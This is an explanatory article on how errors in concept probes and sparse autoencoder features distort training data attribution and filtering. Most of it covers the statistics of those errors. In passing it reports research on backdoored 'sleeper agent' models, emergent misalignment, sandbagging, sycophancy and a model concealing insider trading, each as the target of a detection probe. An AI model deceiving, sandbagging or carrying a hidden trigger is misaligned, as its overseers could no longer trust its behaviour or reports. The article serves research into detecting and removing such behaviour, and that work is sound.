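# How errors in concept probes affect training data attribution and filtering

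## What are concept probes, and how do they decide which training data to remove?

A concept probe is a formula that estimates how strongly a piece of text expresses some concept, such as flattery, malice or medical knowledge. Its inputs are the numbers that a neural network computes while processing the text. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent. More recently, they have used them to find the training examples behind a language model's unwanted behaviour, so that developers can remove those examples and retrain the model.

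Probes are useful because a language model learns from far more text than people can read. But the choice of training data then depends on the probe's accuracy. When the probe is wrong, developers delete harmless documents that score high, and the model keeps learning from harmful documents that score low. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how noisy measurements affect conclusions, but few studies have applied it to probes and training data.

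### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

Probes rest on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that a text contains more of the concept the further its activation lies along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, calls this the linear representation hypothesis and treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings. The evidence for it is that simple probes work for many concepts and models, and that researchers have changed models' behaviour by adding such directions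 to the activations. However, the survey lists several kinds of representation that no single direction captures.

The usual way to find a direction is to fit a linear probe. Researchers gather texts that express the concept and texts that do not, record the activations, and fit one weight per entry so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, did this for habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit they had a language model write responses at both extremes of a scoring rubric, and they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, to the activations. They then scored every training document x with the formula

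s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the document's mean activation, μ is the mean over all the training documents, and ŵ is the fitted direction, scaled to length one. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A score of zero means the document is average along this direction, and a positive score means it is on the side of the concept. The score has no natural unit, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a document counts as an example of the concept.

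A difference-of-means direction, which is simpler still, is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average activation of those without it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. They built their direction from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the scores still separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC above 99%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking.

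Dictionary features are learned without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called the dictionary. People then give a direction a meaning by reading the texts on which it is most active. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in pretraining text, then used those labels to train classifiers that need little compute. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing the flagged tokens set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute would have.

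None of these methods shows that the model uses what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy means only that the probe can decode the information from the activations. Later layers may ignore that information, or the probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech.

### Two jobs for a probe

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain and compare the two models. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that doing this for every example takes as many training runs as there are examples, which rules it out for large datasets.

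An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation based on gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change some quantity. The calculation takes the gradient of the training loss on one example, corrects it for the curvature of the loss, and predicts how the parameters would shift if that example counted slightly more. It then uses a second gradient to convert this shift into a change in behaviour. The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Neural networks seldom satisfy this assumption, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite work that found discrepancies between the estimates and actual retraining. Practical versions therefore approximate the curvature, most commonly with EK-FAC.

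A probe can either score the training documents or define the behaviour whose causes the researchers are looking for.

The simplest scoring method is the vector filter, which ranks training examples by the dot product of each example's activation with the concept direction. It is fast because it doesn't calculate the effect of training on each example. In timings from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), it ranked 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while a method that computes gradients took 1,170 seconds. Researchers can also run the filter before any training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) used related dot products, computed from the dataset alone, to predict how a model's expressed values would change in training. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

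In the other job, researchers apply the probe to the model's activation on a test prompt, rather than to the training documents, and use gradients to estimate which training examples would raise the probe's reading. Kowal and colleagues call their version concept influence, which is an influence function whose target is the activation of a concept direction instead of the model's output on a test example. In an early case from image recognition, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) fitted probes for the concept "snake" and for a visual texture, then ranked the training images by how much they had mattered to the probes' predictions. After the researchers removed the 10,000 highest-ranked images and trained again, new probes detected both concepts as accurately as before. Konz and colleagues concluded that a network learns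 such concepts from many examples. They also noted that most of the concept images had received similar attribution scores, in which case removing a fraction of them was unlikely to have a large effect.

Probe errors affect these two uses differently. When a probe scores documents, each score has its own error, and some of these errors are independent of one another. When a probe defines the target, every influence estimate in the ranking relies on the same direction, so an error in that direction affects them all.

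No single use of a probe has worked best in every experiment so far. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half benign and half harmful or faulty, then ranked the examples, removed some and retrained. Concept influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four. The vector filter did well where the training text resembled the test questions, but on a dataset of faulty solutions to arithmetic problems it sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. On real conversations written by volunteers, the vector filter gave the best result. The 5% of the data that it ranked safest produced a model that followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and that scored 0.8 instead of 2.3 for "evil" answers on a 100-point scale. Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient methods where the training data differ greatly from the behaviour of interest, and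 the filters, which need less compute, where the two are similar.

### From direction to retrained model

Whatever its purpose, the probe is used at the start of a five-step process. Goodfire, a company that researches the internals of neural networks, carried out all five steps on real training data in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The study used OLMo 2 7B, an open language model whose developers had given it preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

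1. Direction. Goodfire took 150 prompts on which the model had changed from refusing to complying, and averaged the difference in activation between the new response and the old one. The error that can enter here is a wrong direction: one that partly reflects something else that differs between the two sets of responses, such as their length or tone.

2. Document score. For each of 378,000 training pairs, Goodfire computed the difference in activation between the accepted and the rejected response, and then its cosine similarity to the direction, which is the dot product after scaling both to length one. The error here is measurement error: the score differs from the true amount of the concept in the document.

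3. Influence estimate or ranking. Goodfire sorted the pairs by score. A ranking of this kind treats the presence of a concept as a sign that the example causes the behaviour, and that can be false. Researchers who compute an influence function at this point avoid the assumption but take on the error of the approximation.

4. Removal. Goodfire deleted the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total. Any cut-off produces two kinds of mistake, wrong removals and misses. It can also change which method looks best: with the smallest number of deletions that Goodfire tried, a language model acting as judge and a gradient method both did better than the probe.

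5. Retrained behaviour. Goodfire repeated the preference training without the deleted pairs and tested the new model on 120 prompts. The rate of harmful responses was 63% lower. The risk at this last step is to credit the filter with a change that came from somewhere else: chance variation between training runs, mistakes by the model that grades the answers, or simply having less data.

A retraining check guards against that last risk by comparing a model trained on the filtered data with one trained after randomly removing the same number of examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the training twelve times for each filter they tested, with different starting values and data orderings.

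Their results also show that training examples containing the same concept can affect a model's behaviour differently. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In their first experiment, every training example contained bad career advice, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Deleting the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, while deleting the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. A perfect yes-or-no classifier for bad advice could not have picked out either group, because it would have given every example the same label. In a second experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text,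 separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Filtering with either could change the misalignment rate, but the influence scores worked better.

### Counting the mistakes

Goodfire's 63% measures the change in the model, not how many of the 30,000 deleted pairs should have been deleted. Measuring that would require a true label for each pair. Real text collections lack such labels, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) observes, so researchers usually test attribution methods on datasets where they have planted known bad examples.

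Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, 2,000 of which express the concept. A probe with a fixed cut-off flags 90% of those 2,000 and 5% of the rest.

| | Express the concept | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The probe flags 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful documents, so its recall, the share of harmful documents that it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is only about 27%, or 1,800 of 6,700. Deleting every flagged document would therefore remove nearly three harmless documents for each harmful one and still leave 200 harmful ones in place. The probe classifies 94.9% of the collection correctly, but its precision is low because harmful documents are so rare that the 5% of harmless documents it flags outnumber the 90% of harmful documents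 it flags. If half the documents expressed the concept, as in the planted datasets of Kowal and colleagues, the same probe would have a precision of almost 95%.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the unwanted data but also removes more data that should be kept. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They also found that a poor classifier could still filter well if they lowered the threshold and accepted more wrong removals.

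Measurement error is the difference between the probe's score and the true amount of the concept. When the score is a simple flag, 1 for present and 0 for absent, the error is +1 for the 4,900 documents wrongly flagged, −1 for the 200 missed and 0 for the other 94,900. Because wrong flags far outnumber misses, the probe flags 6.7% of the collection when only 2% expresses the concept. Anyone who relied on these flags would also tend to underestimate how strongly the concept affects the trained model, which statisticians call attenuation bias.

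Rosser and Lee report real counts of the same kind. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and had each method remove 6,000 documents. The probe removed 4,583 of the bad examples and 1,417 of the harmless ones, so its precision and recall were both 76.4%. Retraining on the remaining documents cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.72% to 2.65%, whereas random removal cut it to 13.94%. Removing more bad examples did not always lead to fewer misaligned answers. EK-FAC removed 4,249 bad examples and a ranking by shifts in activation removed 4,058, but the retrained model gave misaligned answers 12.15% of the time after EK-FAC filtering and 6.14% after filtering by activation shifts. Rosser and Lee don't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, so part of that gap may be chance. The rest would have to come from which documents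 each method removed, since some bad examples do more harm than others.

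## What goes wrong in a linear probe?

Wrong removals and misses, like those of the probe in Rosser and Lee's test, have several sources. A direction fitted to few examples is imprecise, and a different sample would have given a different direction. The direction may also follow something that merely accompanies the concept in the examples. And a direction that works on the examples may fail on documents of another kind. Collecting more examples of the same sort makes the direction more precise, but it doesn't break a misleading correlation or make the examples resemble the documents. (Dictionary features have these problems and some of their own.)

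### Random error from few examples

The effect of sample size is easiest to see in a difference-of-means direction, d. Suppose researchers compute it from n₁ examples with the concept and n₀ examples without it, all drawn independently. Let Σ₁ and Σ₀ be the covariance matrices of the activations in the two groups, which describe how widely the activations spread. Then the covariance of the direction is

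Cov(d) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀

Each group adds its own error, so the smaller group limits the precision. If a developer has 20 examples of a rare behaviour, adding a million ordinary texts will not reduce the error Σ₁/20 from those examples.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved a similar result for several ways of fitting a concept direction, usually called a "concept activation vector" in research on image classifiers. They held the concept examples fixed and increased N, the number of randomly drawn reference examples. The variance of the vector, summed over its entries, fell as 1/N for logistic regression, support vector machines and difference of means, so ten times as many reference examples cut the typical error to about a third. Experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models roughly followed this rate, and difference of means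 varied least for a given amount of computing. Because the concept examples stayed fixed, the result doesn't cover the error from having few of them.

A document's score is a dot product with the direction, so its variance falls at the same rate. But the variance of quantities computed from such scores may not fall as quickly. The best-known example is the TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score, which summarises how a concept affects a classifier. It is the share of inputs for which a small step along the concept direction would raise the classifier's output. When Wenkmann and Garreau increased N, the variance of this share fell at first and then, in most settings, levelled off. They attribute the plateau to borderline inputs, for which the step has almost no effect.

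Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain the plateau with a simple model. For one input, let m be the true effect of the step and S the estimated effect, which is normally distributed around m with variance σ²/N. The probability that S is positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If m is positive, this probability approaches 1 as N grows, and if m is negative it approaches 0. If m is exactly zero, the probability is one half for every N, so more data never settle the sign.

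Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the reference examples among several vectors and averaging the resulting TCAV scores, since averaging s independent runs divides the variance by s. Schnoor and colleagues object that each vector then rests on fewer examples, which makes it noisier and pulls the average towards one half. They prefer to use all the examples for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, Φ(αS), where S is the estimated effect and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An estimate near zero then counts as about one half. With α = √N/σ, the smooth count equals the probability that the true effect m is positive, assuming that all values of m were equally likely beforehand. A smaller α gives the same average as the split method with roughly a third less variance. These results assume normally distributed estimates with a known variance.

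A filter with a cut-off also turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. If the documents' scores are spread evenly around the cut-off, the same normal model predicts that the share of documents whose answer changes from one sample of N examples to the next falls only as 1/√N. Cutting that share to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many examples. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on a training set.

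One easy check is to compare the direction with directions that contain only noise. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used two such controls: a random direction and a difference of means computed after flipping each example's label with probability one half. When added to OLMo-3's activations at five stages of pretraining, the real vectors changed the model's expressed traits three to ten times as much as the controls did. A direction that has no more effect than the controls is probably noise, but a larger effect doesn't guarantee that the direction tracks the intended concept.

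A few positive examples can be enough to train a probe in favourable conditions. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam emails and for dishonest answers on one to ten positive examples. They paired these with either equally few negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 emails or 340 answers). Using all the negatives raised the AUC of the five best types of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, this gain almost disappeared. Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the synthetic emails.

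The test conditions were easier than those of data filtering. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked and questions to which it knew the answer. That removed many of the hardest cases, which a developer filtering a real collection would have to keep. The main spam test also used emails from the same collection as the training examples. When they applied the probes to text messages instead, the extra negatives raised the AUC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. Half of each test set was positive, which doesn't affect AUC or recall but hides the low precision that results when harmful documents are rare.

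### Directions that merely correlate with the concept

Some errors come from the way a probe divides its weight among the directions in activation space. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed regression probes, which predict a number, such as a rating, from the activation. They described each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. After subtracting the averages, the probe minimises

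Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where zᵢⱼ is the coordinate of text j along direction i, fⱼ is the target for that text and wᵢ is the weight on the direction. The number λ sets a penalty on large weights, which is called regularisation. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares, and with a positive λ it is ridge regression.

Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the weights don't interact and one can solve for each separately. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives wᵢ(Σⱼ zᵢⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zᵢⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of texts, n, turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

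wᵢ = covᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ/n)

Here covᵢ is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σᵢ² is the variance along the direction.

When λ is zero, a linear probe can give a large weight to a direction unrelated to the target if activations vary very little along that direction. In a finite sample, even an unrelated direction has some covariance with the target by chance, typically about σᵢσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Its weight is then about σ_f/(σᵢ√n), which grows without limit as activations vary less along the direction.

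For example, in a linear probe fitted to 8,000 texts and a target with a standard deviation of 1, a direction with standard deviation 2 and a real covariance of 1 with the target gets a weight of 1/4, its covariance divided by its variance. An unrelated direction with standard deviation 0.01 has a chance covariance of about 0.00011 and a variance of 0.0001, so its weight is about 1.1, over four times as large. Setting the ridge penalty λ to 10,000 adds 1.25 to both variances. The weights become 0.19 and 0.00009, so the penalty nearly eliminates the noise and keeps most of the signal.

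On texts like those in the sample, the unrelated direction typically contributes only 1.1 × 0.01, or 0.011, to the score, compared with 0.5 from the genuine direction. If other documents vary fifty times as much along the unrelated direction, its contribution rises to about 0.56 and exceeds that of the genuine direction. A large weight on a direction that varies little in the sample can therefore go unnoticed until the probe is used on different text.

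Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on two networks. One was a toy transformer that predicts symbols generated by a process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the correct output exactly. The other was Llama-2-7B, an open language model, which they probed for the birth years of 8,000 people. To test whether Llama used a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the other person's. In the toy transformer, they shifted the represented probabilities of the hidden states and compared the output with the correct one. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses directions by how well such interventions work.

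| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

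Probe loss is the mean squared error in reading the target from the activations, and intervention loss is the mean squared error of the output after the intervention. Least squares had the lowest probe loss in both networks, but its directions were almost perpendicular to those that changed the output. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

Testing the probe on new examples would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the training split to 0.38 on the rest of the data, while the ridge error only rose from 0.27 to 0.28. It would not have exposed the problem in the toy transformer, because least squares still predicted the target about ten times as accurately as ridge on unseen sequences, even though the network's output hardly responded to the directions it used. Chance covariance can't explain the main toy result,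 because Emneby and colleagues fitted those probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. They leave open why directions with so little effect on the output carried information about the target.

These experiments support regularisation, with some limits. The theory covers regression probes, but most probes in practice use logistic regression, and the evidence from language models comes from one model and one attribute. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ by its intervention loss, a test that few developers run. An inert direction may still sort documents well, because sorting only requires the correlation to hold in the collection.

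Too much regularisation can make a probe pick up irrelevant differences between the groups. As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the difference-of-means direction, because each covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group means, where p is the share of positive examples. A difference-of-means probe doesn't inflate low-variance directions, but it includes every direction along which the two groups differ, even if it is irrelevant to the concept. In Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction as λ increased, then away from it once λ was too large.

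Standardising the activations before fitting can bring the inflation back. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, fit the probe, and then divide each weight by the same standard deviation to return to the original scale. The second division enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found a case in a pretrained model where the resulting direction captured no more variation than a random one.

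Jiang also showed that a probe's direction is only one of many that can read the same quantity. After Jiang deleted the direction from a small network's activations, a new probe reached an accuracy of 0.988, compared with 0.987 before. For example, if an activation contains the label in two separate coordinates, a probe can use either one or any mix of them with equal accuracy. If the two coordinates stop agreeing in other text, these probes will rank the documents differently.

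Regularisation also can't remove a correlation that is built into the examples. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for behaviours such as sycophancy and deliberate underperformance after filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions in the system prompt. The AUC fell by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the setting, because much of the probes' accuracy had come from that text.

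Even a direction that detects its concept correctly may not track the harm that developers want to prevent. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on false versions of twelve news facts, each in two forms. For one form, they had a model write answers under an instruction to assert the falsehood. For the other, they described a world in which it was true. Training on the instructed answers produced more misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts. They then scored both datasets along eight directions for character traits. Both scored higher than matched true datasets on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other on every trait. The directions had detected the falsehood that both datasets shared, so a filter based on them would have missed the difference in how much misalignment the datasets produced.

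### Text unlike the examples

Researchers often fit probes to synthetic texts that show a concept at its extremes, as Rosser and Lee did, and then score ordinary documents. This can fail. Suppose the score is c + 0.5u, where c is the true amount of the concept and u is how formal the text sounds. If every positive synthetic example has c = 3 and u = 1, and every negative example has c = −3 and u = −1, the scores are 3.5 and −3.5. The probe separates the two groups perfectly, even though its score partly depends on formality.

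Ordinary documents differ much less in the concept than the synthetic ones do. Let c have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the real collection and u a standard deviation of 1, with the two uncorrelated. The concept now contributes 0.09 to the variance of the score and formality contributes 0.25, so only about 26% of the variance comes from the concept. Statisticians call this share the reliability of the score. The top-ranked documents would mostly be formal ones, even though neither the probe nor the meaning of the concept has changed. A cut-off halfway between the synthetic groups would also have no particular meaning for these documents.

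Probes can perform much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts in a mix of 29 public datasets. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.998 on held-out prompts from the same mix. When they left one whole dataset out of training and tested on it, average AUCs for five probe designs were between 0.81 and 0.92, and the result depended heavily on which dataset they left out.

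The activations may still contain the information after such a drop. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A direction fitted to the same kind of task partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but the separation mostly disappeared along a direction fitted to other tasks, especially for long answers. Probes fitted to each task still worked well, which suggests that the direction had changed. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found a related pattern for sycophancy: their five datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. Transfer improved when they first reduced the activations to three directions derived from role-played characters, such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser, though some probes then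 did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

A linear probe that averages activations over a text can fail simply because the text is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks embedded in very long stretches of code. Averaging dilutes a local signal, because a harmful passage of 200 tokens in a 20,000-token document supplies only 1% of the activations being averaged. A probe that averages over short sliding windows and keeps the highest result missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, although it was also trained only on short prompts.

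Small spelling changes can also make a probe miss more cases, particularly at a strict cut-off. David and colleagues added about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt, and the AUC of their linear probe fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. But the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The probe read only the activation at the end of the message, where some of the errors were. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, and the effect mostly faded within ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the drop in detection rate from 12 percentage points to 0.9. When every second word contained a typo, the drop with averaging was 4.5 points.

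A probe can score lower on new text without having failed. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe of a model trained on a statistical prediction task explained 64% of the variance in its target on familiar data and 40% on shifted data. The shifted data may have contained less information about the target, in which case no probe could have reached 64% on it.

Some probes do transfer well. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* fitted probes to simple role-play or to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for errors in keeping track of information in a prompt outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed, and on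 five of the six when two of these changes were combined.

Goodfire's direction also came from synthetic prompts, but it ranked real preference data well enough that a model trained on the filtered data gave far fewer harmful responses. One likely reason is that scoring the difference between two responses to the same prompt cancels much of what they share, such as their topic.

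## What goes wrong in a dictionary feature?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labelled examples, so misleading correlations in such examples can't distort them. But for the same reason, nothing ensures that a direction matches the concept a developer wants to filter. People infer what a direction represents afterwards, and they can be wrong.

### How a feature gets its score and its meaning

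For each feature i, the autoencoder computes a score zᵢ from the activation h, then uses the scores to weight the features' directions in the rebuilt activation ĥ:

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here eᵢ is the direction that produces the score, dᵢ is the feature's direction in the dictionary, and bᵢ and c are constants. The function σ sets most scores to zero. Training adjusts all these numbers so that ĥ is close to h while few scores are above zero. One common way is to minimise

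‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation and λ sets the penalty on active features. Another design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores for each token. The dictionaries are large. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trained some with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That is about 28 features for every number in the activation.

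Neither design refers to any concept. A language model usually summarises the passages on which a feature is most active. These passages show what the feature responds to but not which cases it misses, because a missed passage scores zero and never appears among them.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary has several narrow features instead of one for a whole concept. Jin and colleagues give the example of mathematics, which may be split into features for algebra and geometry. Splitting lowers recall if a developer finds only some of the features. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 documents give risky financial advice: 900 about cryptocurrency, 600 about shares and 500 about loans. Each topic has its own feature, which flags all the risky documents on that topic and 1% of the other 98,000 documents. The cryptocurrency feature alone has a recall of 45% and a precision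 of 48%. All three together have a recall of 100%, but their precision is only about 40% if their wrong flags don't overlap.

Feature absorption leaves a gap in a general feature. In an example from *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a dictionary may learn one feature for India and another for Asia that is active on every Asian country except India.

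The penalty on active features explains why. Suppose that rebuilding the activation of a text about India takes 3 units of an "Asia" direction and 4 units of a perpendicular direction specific to India. With two separate features, the scores add up to 7. A single feature along the combined direction does the same with a score of √(3² + 4²), or 5. TopK has the same bias, since the combined feature uses one of the k places instead of two. Jin and colleagues proved that both designs favour such combinations because they evaluate each text separately and don't reward using a feature consistently across texts.

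Absorption lowers a feature's recall on particular kinds of documents. If a flattery feature misses a random 30% of flattering documents, filtering with it leaves a little of every kind of flattery in the training data. If the 30% it misses are instead all the compliments on users' poems, filtering leaves those in and removes every other kind. Recall is 70% in both cases, but in the second the retrained model may flatter users' poems as much as before.

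Researchers usually measure splitting and absorption with the first letters of words, because the right answer is known. For example, they fit a probe for words that start with S and find the features that best detect those words. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual test for splitting, which checks whether adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. A word counts as absorbed if the probe detects its first letter, the main features don't, and another feature with a similar direction represents the letter instead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption, in which the main features are active but too weakly, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

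On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 19.9% and an average of 1.115 features per letter, or 29 features for 26 letters. They then added a penalty on pairs of features with similar directions, to discourage spreading one concept over both. Absorption fell to 5.9% and the average to 1.077, and the dictionary rebuilt the activations no less accurately. Absorption was therefore the larger problem in this test, but the rates could be quite different for a concept like flattery, which is much harder to define than a first letter.

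Sparsity can also have the opposite effect, merging narrow concepts into a broad one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analysed a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members. In their model, a single family direction is cheaper than separate directions for the members when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

where λ is now the cost of each active feature, k is the number of members present at once and α is how much each member differs from the family direction. One can derive the formula by comparing costs. Separate features cost λk and leave no error. The family direction costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k, assuming that the members' differences are perpendicular to one another. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.5. In all 30 of their synthetic tests, it came within 15% of the predicted value. A developer looking for apples would then find only a fruit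 feature, which also flags pears, so the loss is in precision rather than recall.

### Features that change with the random seed

Dictionary training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shared only 30% of their features when trained with different seeds. The overlap tended to be higher for smaller models and smaller dictionaries.

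In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%.

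These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% on Llama because the models and criteria differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose, counts a feature as shared only if its directions e and d both match it to the same partner, each with a similarity above 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only d.

Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder affected stability more than the length of training did.

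| Autoencoder (GPT-2, layer 7) | Average active features | Variance explained | In at most 5% of runs | In at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on scores | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most stable design reconstructed the activations least accurately. Stability also doesn't rule out absorption, because the bias towards combined features is present in every run and can produce the same gap each time.

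If a data filter relies on an unstable feature, two developers with the same data and settings could delete different documents. The risk may be lower for broad concepts. In GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. Removing unstable features also damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features.

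An unstable feature may still carry information. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular directions and another learns a direction midway between them. The midway direction has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of the three, so it matches none of them, even though it lies in the space they span. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features as a group occupied much the same space in every run, although the individual directions changed. Features from several runs can therefore serve as repeated measurements of related information.

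### Wrong descriptions

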